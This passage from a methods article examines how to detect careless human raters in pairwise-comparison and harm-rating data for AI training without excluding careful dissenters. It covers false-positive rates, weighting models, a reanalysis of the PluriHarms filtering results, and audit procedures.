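| Variability | chance / 0.62 | worse than chance / chance | chance / 0.60 | chance / 0.66 |
| Longest run of identical answers | chance / 0.64 | chance / chance | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.88 |

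Response time worked well for detecting people who were careless throughout but poorly for detecting those who became careless near the end, probably because an average over the whole questionnaire hides a late burst of speed. A developer can instead look at response times in each third of a session separately.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a measure works at a strict cut-off. In Study 1, personal reliability had an AUC of 0.86 for partly careless people, but it caught only 53% of them at a 5% false-positive rate and 14% at a 1% rate.

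Response time, variability and the longest run together detected fully careless people with an AUC of 0.89. They caught 63% of these people at a 5% false-positive rate and 42% at 1%. Unlike personal reliability, these three measures don't depend on other people's answers. Combining all 14 measures in the study raised the AUC to 0.95 and the share caught at a 5% false-positive rate to 73%. Leaving out other people's answers therefore lowered the share caught by about ten percentage points.

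That set would be much worse at detecting people who are careless for only part of a session, because variability and longest runs were no better than chance at finding them. Repeated items might help, though Goldammer and colleagues did not test them. If a rater starts careful and ends up clicking at random, their answers to comparisons shown once early and once late will match only half the time. A developer should therefore place some of the second showings in the last third of the session.

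Questions with an undisputed answer are another useful signal. The researchers included absurd statements such as "I have never used a computer". Three of these caught 47% of fully careless people in Study 1 at a 5% false-positive rate, and eight caught 95% in Study 4. Eight instructions to select a particular answer caught 69% in Study 5. Dissenters can pass these checks as easily as anyone else because the checks don't ask for an opinion.

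### What changed in the other experiments

Study 2 repeated the first experiment with items all worded in the same direction, so agreeing with every item about a trait was no longer contradictory. Long runs of identical answers and low variability then failed to identify even fully careless people. Low variability was more typical of people told to answer everything carefully than of those told to answer the last third carelessly. The differences between the two studies were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but they fit the idea that identical answers are suspicious only when the items make them implausible.

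The researchers also wanted to know whether showing items one per page or in a grid matters. They couldn't find out because the instructions in Study 3 failed to produce the intended behaviour. Developers who show several ratings on one page therefore have no result from these experiments to rely on.

In Studies 4 and 5, people recruited through Prolific described their own personalities twice. They all answered carefully the first time, and some answered carelessly the second. In Study 4, a combination of all the effective measures identified every careless set of answers without exceeding a 1% false-positive rate. This result is probably too good to expect elsewhere, because the researchers fitted 12 or 13 measures to about 240 completed questionnaires and report no separate sample for testing the combination. A similar combination caught only 61% of partly careless people in Study 5, even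 at a 5% false-positive rate. People may also answer faster the second time because they know the questions, which would make response time look more useful than it is.

### Why the results may be too favourable

Study 1 contained little principled dissent to misclassify, because the script made the actor seem outgoing, conscientious, agreeable, open-minded and calm, which gave careful people little reason to disagree about him. In these conditions, distance from the average is a fairly good sign of carelessness. The researchers also made sure that careful people set the average, which a developer can't do without already knowing who is careful.

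In Studies 4 and 5, people described themselves, which gave them more room to differ, and Mahalanobis distance still worked well. But the published accuracies don't show which careful people it flagged, or whether they had unusual personalities.

Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, found much lower accuracy with real respondents. In simulated data, Mahalanobis distance caught every random responder and flagged almost nobody else. They then asked 605 people to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire online and told 244 of them to rush through it without reading carefully. Mahalanobis distance caught only 18% of the careless people and wrongly flagged 13% of the careful ones. Even–odd consistency caught 19% and wrongly flagged 9%.

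The researchers' most accurate method was a machine-learning model trained on the answers and response times of people who had been told to answer either carefully or carelessly. It caught 60% of the careless people and wrongly flagged 29% of the careful ones. When 10% of the test sample was careless, 81% of the people it flagged had been told to answer carefully.

The two studies' results may differ partly because Goldammer and colleagues averaged personal reliability over many random splits of each scale, while Schroeders and colleagues used a single odd–even split. Some people told to rush may also have read the items anyway. Whatever the reason, accuracy calculated for perfectly random clicking, including the 83% detection rate of the ten-repeat test described earlier, is likely to overstate how well a check works on people.

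### How many flagged raters are careless

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters are careless. The ten-repeat test catches 83% of them and wrongly flags 9% of the other 900. It therefore flags 83 careless raters and 81 careful ones, so a flagged rater has about a 51% chance of being careless. A developer who dismissed everyone flagged would dismiss almost as many careful raters as careless ones.

This probability depends heavily on how common carelessness is. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) reports typical estimates of 8% to 12%, within a published range of 3% to 46%. With the same test, the chance that a flagged rater is careless would be 22% if 3% of raters were careless and 89% if 46% were.

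A developer can estimate the share of careless raters from the share flagged:

share careless = (share flagged − 0.09) / (0.83 − 0.09).

If the test flags 16.4% of raters, the formula gives an estimate of 10% careless. But that estimate can be badly wrong if the assumed false-positive rate is wrong. If careful raters had a self-agreement of 0.77, the average in the conjoint experiments, the test would flag 18% of them. It would then flag 245 of 1,000 raters, and the formula would give an estimate of 21% careless when the true figure was still 10%. Only about a third of those flagged would be careless.

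### Adding a second signal

Suppose the developer adds a second check that, much like the three absurd statements in Study 1, catches 50% of careless raters and wrongly flags 5% of careful ones. Before any checks, the odds that a rater is careless are 1 to 9. Failing the repeats multiplies the odds by 83/9, to about even. If the two checks make independent errors, failing the second multiplies the odds by another 50/5, to about 10 to 1, which raises the probability of carelessness from 51% to 91%.

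| Rule for flagging a rater | Careless raters flagged, out of 100 | Careful raters flagged, out of 900 | Chance that a flagged rater is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the repeats | 83 | 81 | 51% |
| Fails both checks | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| Fails either check | 92 | 122 | 43% |

Requiring two failures before flagging a rater protects careful raters but misses more than half of the careless ones. Flagging raters for either failure catches more careless raters but also flags more careful ones. In Ertuna and colleagues' survey of 1,112 Turkish students, 126 failed an instruction to choose "Neutral". Flagging students for long runs of identical answers or poor even–odd consistency as well raised the total to 155, but nobody knows how many of the extra 29 were careless.

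The 91% figure is correct only if careful raters who fail the repeats are no more likely than other careful raters to fail the second check. Suppose that 30% of the careful raters who fail the repeats also fail the second check, instead of 5%. Then 24 careful raters fail both, and the probability of carelessness is 63%. In the worst case, all 45 careful raters who fail the second check also failed the repeats, and the probability is 48%, slightly lower than after the repeats alone.

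Honest answers can trigger several checks at once. *ADHD-related mental health and school impairments across educational stages*, a study of Japanese young people, gives the example of a parent whose child has severe depression. The parent may give every symptom the same high score, which produces a long run of identical answers with no variability. The researchers therefore excluded people only if Mahalanobis distance also flagged them. This rule might still exclude the parent, because the scores of a child with severe symptoms may be far from the average.

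In pairwise comparisons, a careful rater who finds many outputs nearly equal will change some answers on repeated questions and also create cycles, so failing both checks may only show that the choices were close. A minimum response time complements repeats better, because close choices tend to slow careful people down. Undisputed questions also work well with repeats, since finding two good answers nearly equal doesn't make it harder to notice that a third is gibberish.

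### What to do about a flagged rater

How sure the developer must be before excluding a rater depends on the harm of losing a careful rater and the harm of keeping a careless one. Schroeders and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the consequences of both mistakes instead of treating them as equal. If the two are equally harmful, the developer should exclude anyone who is more likely careless than not. If losing a careful rater is nine times as harmful, the probability of carelessness must exceed 90%. At that threshold, failing the repeats would not be enough to exclude a rater, and failing a second check as well would be enough only if the two checks' errors were close to independent.

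Giving each of the 164 flagged raters ten more repeats would require 1,640 extra comparisons, whereas giving everyone ten more would require 10,000. If all the careful raters had the expected self-agreement of 0.82, about 69 careless raters and 7 careful ones would fail again, so a rater who failed twice would be about 90% likely to be careless. But careful raters with mild preferences are more likely than other careful raters to fail both rounds, which is another reason to choose repeats from each rater's strong preferences.

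*Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gave each rater one unannounced repeat. Eight of the 12 repeats matched, and the study excluded no one for a mismatch. This was sensible, because if 10% of raters are careless, one mismatch raises the probability that a rater is careless to only about 24%.

The developer can also ask the rater to explain a few choices. These should include some that agree with the majority as well as some that don't, so that the rater doesn't feel pressured to conform.

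A developer does not have to exclude all of a rater's answers. Goldammer and colleagues mention change-point analysis, a method for detecting when someone switches from careful to careless answering. The developer can then keep the earlier answers and treat the later ones as missing.

### Giving less weight to inconsistent raters

Reducing a rater's influence looks like a compromise between keeping and excluding them. Developers often combine pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score and assumes that raters are more likely to choose the output with the higher score. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, add an accuracy parameter, γ, for each rater:

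probability that the rater chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(score of A − score of B))).

A rater who clicks at random has γ = 0, and the larger γ is, the more reliably a rater chooses the higher-scoring output. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes how raters therefore have more influence when their γ is large and little when it is very small. If the developer uses the model to decide which of two outputs is better, each vote counts in proportion to the rater's γ.

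The third column shows the weights the formula gives if γ is 1 for a careful majority rater who chooses A over B 90% of the time. The fourth column shows the result if the developer instead calculates the size of γ from each rater's self-agreement and counts each vote in favor of the output the rater chose.

| Rater | Chance of choosing A | Weight from fit with the shared scores | Weight from the rater's own repeats |
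|---|---|---|---|
| Careful majority rater | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful dissenter | 0.1 | −1 | 1 |
| Careful rater with a mild preference for A | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Careful rater who is nearly undecided | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Random clicker | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With weights based on the shared scores, the dissenter's vote for B counts as a full vote for A. Jin and colleagues interpret a negative γ as an "adversarial" user who knows the right order and reports its opposite. That may be reasonable when people compare the populations of countries, one of the tasks in their tests, but not when they say which chatbot answer they prefer.

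Weights based on a rater's own repeats treat firm dissenters and firm majority raters alike, but they reduce the influence of careful but undecided raters. One vote from a firm rater counts as much as five from a nearly undecided one. This can reverse a result. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer B and choose it 70% of the time, while the other 30% firmly prefer A and choose it 90% of the time. Without weights, A gets 48% of the votes and loses. With weights, A gets 62% and wins, even though every rater was careful and most prefer B.

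Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model carelessness more directly. They assume that each rater makes an informed judgment with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. Their algorithm estimates how likely each choice is to have been informed:

probability that a choice was informed = qy / (qy + (1 − q)/2),

where y is the probability, under the current scores, that an informed rater would make that choice. The algorithm then averages these probabilities over all the rater's choices to get a new value of q, updates the scores, and repeats the process.

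This method also penalizes dissent. Suppose q starts at 0.8 and an informed rater would choose A with probability 0.9. A vote for A is then 88% likely to have been informed, and a vote for B only 44%. If the scores stay fixed and all the comparisons are like this one, the careful dissenter's q falls to 0.49, 0.21 and 0.08 in the first three rounds. The random clicker's falls more slowly, to 0.66, 0.53 and 0.43, because half of the clicker's votes match the majority. (The published method also includes a prior, which slows these changes.)

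The method can still be useful when the aim is to recover a shared ranking. Aczel and colleagues tested it on comparisons of compressed images by people who had not passed a visual screening test. When they repeatedly resampled the raters, the method identified the official best system 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a model that did not account for rater quality. The gain was small when the raters were reliable, and the method needed many comparisons per rater. Some of the people who had not passed the screening test agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. The researchers treated these raters' votes as noise, though consistent disagreement could also reflect a different idea of what makes an image look good.

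Chatbot leaderboards can use similar weights. *am-ELO* (2025) adds rater ability to the Elo system, which ranks chatbots by their wins in pairwise comparisons. Before using such a method, a developer should check whether it estimates ability from a rater's own repeats or from agreement with the ranking. If the aim is to learn how many people prefer each output, every rater who stays in the dataset should have equal weight, and the developer can correct the totals for flips as described earlier.

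### A decision procedure

The developer should complete the first four steps before seeing any answers. Otherwise they could easily settle on a cut-off that happens to remove inconvenient raters.

1. **Decide what the raters are for.** If they are applying the developer's own standard, agreement with experts is a suitable check. If they are giving their own views, only within-rater signals and undisputed questions should count against them.

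2. **Build the checks into the task.** Include at least ten repeats per rater with the sides swapped, and put some of the second showings near the end. Add a "no preference" button, a few undisputed comparisons and a block that asks for the worse output. Record when the rater first chooses an output.

3. **Measure the false-positive rate in a pilot.** Recruit people whose care the developer can confirm by discussing their choices with them, and include some who hold minority views. Even 50 careful people give only a rough estimate. If the check flags four or five of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

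4. **Write down the cut-offs and the response to each result.** State how much worse it is to lose a careful rater than to keep a careless one. Use fixed cut-offs from the pilot, not ones that depend on the final sample. Ertuna and colleagues set their cut-off for the longest run at two standard deviations above the sample's average, which came to about 21 identical answers. Those who had failed the instruction check averaged only 15. Careless people raise both the average and the standard deviation, so this kind of cut-off becomes more lenient as carelessness becomes more common.

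5. **Score the raters without looking at their views.** Whoever calculates the scores should not see which outputs a rater preferred or how often the rater agreed with others.

6. **Give more repeats to anyone who fails one check.** Choose comparisons in which that rater expressed a strong preference, and keep the rater's answers in the meantime. A rater who contradicts nearly every swapped repeat is probably choosing by side and can go straight to the next step.

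7. **Question anyone who fails again or fails two different kinds of check.** Ask for reasons for a few choices. Keep a rater whose reasons refer to the outputs and address the criterion, however unusual the view. If the rater misread the instructions, explain them and ask for the affected comparisons again.

8. **Exclude a rater only if the probability of carelessness is above the level set in step 4.** Use the pilot's false-positive rate to calculate it, and don't multiply the odds for two checks that the same careful people tend to fail. If the rater became careless partway through, remove only the later answers.

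9. **Analyse the data with and without the excluded raters.** Ertuna and colleagues did this for every property of their questionnaire. If the main result changes, publish both versions and examine the excluded answers before deciding which to use.

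## Testing whether a filter removes dissenters

Comparing results with and without the excluded raters shows whether a filter changed the results, but not whose answers it removed. A filter that catches many careless raters may still remove careful dissenters more often than other careful raters. A developer can audit the filter for this, but the most obvious comparison is nearly useless on its own.

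### Auditing a filter

The audit needs every rater's answers, including those the developer plans to exclude.

1. Flag raters using only their own answers and timings. Check that other people's answers didn't enter indirectly, for example by determining which items count as similar.

2. Compare how often flagged and retained raters agree with the majority. Leave each rater's own answer out of the majority used for that rater. Otherwise, in a panel of five where everyone answers at random, each person would agree with the majority 69% of the time instead of 50%.

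3. Compare the two sets of raters by average score and by any groups on record, such as age, first language or politics. Calculate the share of each group that the filter flags, as well as the number.

4. Measure how the labels move. For each item, calculate the share of raters giving each answer before and after filtering, and count the items whose majority changes. Then remove the same number of raters at random, several hundred times, to see how much movement comes from having a smaller sample.

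5. Repeat the comparison at several cut-offs, such as flagging 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of raters. A filter may remove mostly random clickers at a strict cut-off and begin to remove one side of an argument at a looser one.

In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) compared how many raters from each political group were removed by CrowdTruth, the norm-based filter described earlier. Among the raters of a set of YouTube comments, it removed 8 Democrats, 9 Republicans and 8 independents. Among the raters of a set of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, it removed 3 Democrats, 12 Republicans and 2 independents.

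How lopsided the second result is depends on how many Republicans there were to begin with. If they made up a third of the raters, 12 or more of the 17 removed would be Republican by chance only about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 7% if they made up half. Republicans in that dataset also agreed less with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 compared with 0.28 for Democrats and 0.29 for independents. That could reflect a wider range of views or more carelessness, and the number removed isn't enough to tell which.

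### Why a gap in agreement proves little

If flagged raters agree with the majority much less than retained raters, the filter may be removing dissenters. But careless raters also agree less with the majority, so a filter that removed only careless raters would produce a gap too.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters click at random, 810 are careful majority raters, and 90 are careful dissenters who oppose the majority on 30% of comparisons. With a flip rate of 0.1, the random clickers agree with the majority 50% of the time, the careful majority raters 90%, and the dissenters 66%. The ten-repeat test flags 83% of the random clickers and 9% of the careful majority raters. The table compares a fair version of the test, which also flags 9% of the dissenters, with an unfair version that flags a third of them.

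| | Fair test | Unfair test |
|---|---|---|
| Careful dissenters removed, out of 90 | 8 | 30 |
| Flagged raters' agreement with the majority | 69% | 68% |
| Retained raters' agreement with the majority | 87% | 87% |

The unfair test removes almost four times as many dissenters as the fair one, yet the gap barely changes. Looking only at the comparisons that dissenters dispute helps a little, since flagged raters agree with the majority on 66% of those under the fair test and 59% under the unfair one. But a developer who saw 59% wouldn't know that a fair test would have given 66%.

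If the developer randomizes which side each option appears on, careless raters who ignore the content should agree with the majority about half the time on any set of two-way choices. If flagged raters agree significantly less than half the time on some set, at least some of them must be responding to the content and choosing against the majority. They may be dissenters, or they may have misread the task.

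The best evidence comes from people already known to be careful, such as those in the pilot described earlier. The developer runs the filter on careful people from both sides of disputed comparisons and compares the two groups' false-positive rates. With about 40 people in each group, the test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 9% versus 33%. The developer would need about 220 people in each group to detect a difference of 9% versus 18%, and few pilots could recruit that many.

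Interviews after the main study can also help. The developer should interview random samples of flagged and retained raters, without telling the interviewer who was flagged. Otherwise the interviewer may take a flagged rater's hesitant explanation as proof of carelessness. Careless raters are probably less willing to be interviewed, so the developer should report how many people in each sample refused. If half the flagged raters refuse and the rest give good reasons, the share of flagged raters who were careful could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

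### Reversing a careful rater's answers

A developer who can't find enough real dissenters can simulate them by copying a careful rater's record and reversing the answers on contested comparisons, such as those where at least 30% of raters chose the less popular output. If the rater saw a contested comparison twice, the developer must reverse both answers. The developer then runs each check on the original and the copy.

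Suppose the original rater agrees with the majority 90% of the time, and the developer reverses 30% of the answers in a copy of the rater's record. The copy agrees with the majority about 66% of the time, so a filter requiring 75% agreement would keep the original and reject the copy, even though both have the same self-agreement. If a supposedly within-rater check gives the copy a different score, the check may depend on other people's views. Psychometric synonyms, for example, can fail this test.

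A badly made copy can also change the score. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Reversing only the last answer creates a circular triad that wasn't in the rater's answers, so the developer should reverse either all the comparisons in a complete set or none of them.

The simulation is good at finding hidden norms and programming mistakes, but it can't show how real dissenters behave. The copy keeps the original rater's timings, whereas people tend to give minority answers more slowly. It also keeps the original rater's firmness on every item, though a real dissenter may find different items difficult.

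A developer can see how much this matters by making the artificial dissenter less firm. Suppose five of the ten repeats are contested, and the dissenter makes their usual choice 70% of the time on those and 90% on the others. The ten-repeat test would flag this person 35% of the time, compared with 9% for a rater who is equally firm on everything. The simulation can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the developer chose the 70%.

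Reversal is also a poor model of dissent on rating scales. Turning a harm rating of 90 into 10, and 10 into 90, creates a rater who thinks a request for the weather is dangerous and a request for a bomb is fine. Most real disagreement about harm is probably between stricter and more lenient people. A better way to simulate a dissenter is to subtract 30 points from every rating and set any negative result to 0. This difference matters for the main published example of filtering by consistency.

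### Filtering the PluriHarms ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how removing the less consistent raters changed the harm ratings of the 150 PluriHarms prompts. They measured consistency with the theme-based ratio described earlier. Three language models assigned the prompts to harm themes, and the researchers kept only the assignments that all three agreed on. They counted a theme only if it had at least five prompts.

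For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's ratings.

The random sets contained as many prompts as the theme did. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A rater who clicked at random would average about 1.

Harm ratings from raters with below-median inconsistency averaged 13.2 points higher than those from the other raters. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, with a rating of 50 dividing harmful from harmless.

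These figures make the effect of the filter look larger than it was. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only half as much, or 6.6 points.

The published figure of 18.6% may combine the effects of two opposite filters. The researchers simulated panels of five raters drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) with only the more consistent raters, and on 11 with only the less consistent ones. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150.

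Removing half the raters at random would also change some verdicts. If the share of people calling a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the prompts, a random half would give a different majority from the full group on about six of them. The number would be higher if many prompts divided people nearly equally, and many probably do, because PluriHarms uses prompts chosen to provoke disagreement. The filter therefore probably changed more verdicts than random removal would have, but perhaps not many more.

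Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people with unstable judgments are more permissive, so their inconsistency doesn't average out, and counting everyone equally gives their answers too much weight. If this is right, the filter corrects a bias. But if the lenient raters are careful people who score badly on this measure for another reason, the filter removes a minority view about harm. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

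The consistency measure in PluriHarms should be read with some caution, because a rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on the same theme can look inconsistent. Language models grouped the prompts, and the same groups applied to every rater. *(De)Noise* (2024) suggests instead defining which inputs are similar separately for each person.

The measure also leaves little room to separate careful people from careless ones. The published statistics imply that the average ratio was about 0.85, not far below the 1 expected from random clicking. And cutting at the median removes half the raters, even if all of them are careful.

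### Ratings near the end of the scale

The limits of the scale could also explain the link between leniency and inconsistency. This is a conjecture, and the calculations behind it are not from the paper.

Suppose two raters each rate a prompt twice, and their ratings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. The first rater's underlying judgment is 50, and the two ratings will differ by 15 points or more about 48% of the time. The second rater's underlying judgment is 100, and the two ratings will differ by that much only about 22% of the time, because any rating that would have gone above 100 is recorded as 100. The second, stricter rater looks more than twice as consistent, even though both are equally erratic.

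This example uses differences between pairs of ratings, whereas the PluriHarms filter used a ratio of variances. Dividing by each rater's own baseline corrects for some of the compression, because a rater whose ratings are all near 100 also has a small baseline. But it doesn't help when the top of the scale compresses ratings on one theme more than on the rest.

In a hypothetical example, a strict rater and a lenient rater make no errors and rank 12 prompts in the same order of harm. Six prompts concern serious crime and six concern something milder. If the scale had no upper or lower limit, the lenient rater would score every prompt 40 points lower.

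| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of crime prompts | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 |
| Ratings of milder prompts | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 |
| Inconsistency ratio for crime | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Inconsistency ratio for the milder theme | 0.40 | 0.15 |

On the crime prompts, the lenient rater appears four times as inconsistent as the strict one, even though neither has contradicted themselves. On the milder prompts the difference reverses, because the lenient rater's answers bunch together at the bottom of the scale. The two raters' inconsistency scores are almost the same when averaged over both themes.

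The scale could therefore produce the published correlation only if compression at the top outweighed compression at the bottom. This might happen if most of the themes contained prompts that people rated fairly harmful. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the ratings as heavily unimodal, meaning they cluster around a single peak. The explanation is more plausible if that peak is near the top of the scale, and it probably fails if the peak is near the bottom.

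Careless raters could also account for some of the link. Someone who picks points on the scale at random averages 50 whatever the prompts are, and so looks lenient if careful people average more. But if careful people averaged 70, random clickers would have to make up about two-thirds of the less consistent half to produce the whole 13.2-point gap. That is about a third of all raters, well above the usual estimates of 8% to 12%.

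### What a reanalysis could settle

Li and colleagues said they would release the ratings and anonymous information about the raters. With those data, a researcher could first plot each rater's inconsistency against their mean harm rating. If the scale compresses ratings at both ends, the plot would show a hump, because the strictest and the most lenient raters would both appear consistent. If inconsistency kept rising among the most lenient raters, compression would be a less convincing explanation.

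A second test would use only themes where a rater's average was between about 35 and 65, far enough from the ends of the scale for most ratings to have room to vary. If the correlation fell from −0.65 to near zero, the scale was probably responsible. If it stayed strong, that would support the researchers' account, although lenient people might still divide the prompts into themes differently.

A simulation could estimate how much of the correlation the scale creates. The researcher would give every artificial rater the same amount of noise, match each one's leniency to a real person's, and keep the ratings between 0 and 100. If these artificial raters also produced a correlation near −0.65, the correlation in the real data would be no evidence that lenient people are less stable.

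The most direct test needs new data. The original raters, or similar people, would rate some prompts twice, and the researcher would compare how much strict and lenient raters changed their ratings on prompts they had first placed near 50. These prompts would differ from person to person, because a lenient rater gives 50 to a more serious request than a strict one does. If lenient raters still changed their ratings more, neither the ends of the scale nor the choice of themes could easily explain it. Even that result would justify removing only unstable answers, not lenient raters whose answers are stable.

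### Which groups score low on consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether personal characteristics predicted a rater's inconsistency. Their data on 97 raters included race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online toxicity and psychological traits. None of these predicted inconsistency at the 5% significance level. The theme accounted for about half of the variation that the model left unexplained, and lasting differences between raters accounted for about 11%.

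A weak predictor can still affect which raters the filter removes. Women's average ratio was 0.044 higher than men's, holding the other characteristics constant. That is small compared with the overall variation, but about half a standard deviation of the differences between raters. If the estimate were exactly right, a cut at the median would remove about 60% of women and 40% of men. But the true difference could be zero or twice as big, so the result doesn't show whether the filter treats women fairly.

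The absence of clear demographic differences is also weak evidence that a filter keeps dissenters. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, but people with the same background can still differ in leniency. A filter could therefore remove lenient people from every background in equal proportion. The comparison of average scores would reveal this, but an audit of demographic groups alone would not.

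The PluriHarms results also differ from those of Clayton and colleagues' survey about news articles, in which older people were much more consistent than younger ones and women were more consistent than men. The two studies used different tasks and different measures of consistency, so a developer can't assume that a group that does well on one check will do well on another.

Raters working in a second language might label less consistently, because they may miss a nuance on one occasion and catch it on the next. In 2023, Gavin Abercrombie, Dirk Hovy and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran tested this with hate-speech labels in English and German, and didn't find the drop in consistency they expected. They had expected it partly because earlier research suggested that offensive phrases feel weaker in a second language. Average self-agreement was 74.5%, almost the same as the 74.2% that Abercrombie and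 colleagues later found among people whose first language was English.

This is reassuring, but a single null result can't rule out a modest difference. If working in a second language lowered a careful rater's expected self-agreement from 0.82 to 0.77, the ten-repeat test would flag 18% of such raters instead of 9%. Chatbot answers are also usually longer than the posts in hate-speech datasets, which gives a second-language reader more chances to miss something. A developer who relies on second-language raters should measure their false-positive rate separately in the pilot.

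### Estimating reliability within known groups

*NUTMEG* is a statistical model for removing careless answers while keeping minority views. It compares raters with other members of their own group instead of with everyone. It builds on MACE, described earlier, but allows each group to have its own correct label for each item.

The model estimates those labels together with each rater's competence, θ, which here is the probability that the rater gives their own group's label instead of answering carelessly. Suppose there are two possible labels and a careless answer is like a coin toss. A rater who matches the reference label a fraction m of the time then has

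θ = 2m − 1.

A careful dissenter who matches their own group 90% of the time has a θ of 0.8. If the model compared the same person with the overall majority and found 66% agreement, θ would be only 0.32.

The researchers tested the *NUTMEG* model on artificial data similar to the reversed-answer simulation. The data included 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels each. On some items, the groups' correct labels were opposites. Each rater also had a personal rate of answering at random. The correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.81 for *NUTMEG* and 0.58 for MACE. *NUTMEG* estimated reliability about equally well for majority and minority raters.

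This requires a group label for every rater and enough members of each group on every item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five answers per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's correct labels, but when it made up 10%, the same accuracy required more than 15. If 20% of raters belong to the minority and each item gets five raters at random, about a third of items will have no minority rater. Within-rater checks don't need group labels or several people on the same item, but they need repeats or other extra questions, which existing datasets often lack.

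The researchers trained language models on real data to predict how different demographic groups would rate texts for politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, labels from *NUTMEG* produced better predictions than labels from MACE, from a majority vote or from the unfiltered answers. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that judgments of offensiveness in that dataset did not vary systematically by demographic group.

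That result shows the method's main weakness for protecting dissenters, which is that it is still a norm-based index within each group. If sex is the only characteristic on record, a woman who disagrees with most other women in the dataset gets a low reliability estimate, however consistent her answers are.

The paper mentions that a developer could instead group raters by how they answer, but it does not test this. Grouping raters this way might protect dissenters whose views don't follow demographic lines. It could also protect fixed responders, because people who always click left agree with one another perfectly and might form their own group. The developer would still need to swap the sides on some repeated comparisons to find out whether the members of that group had a view.
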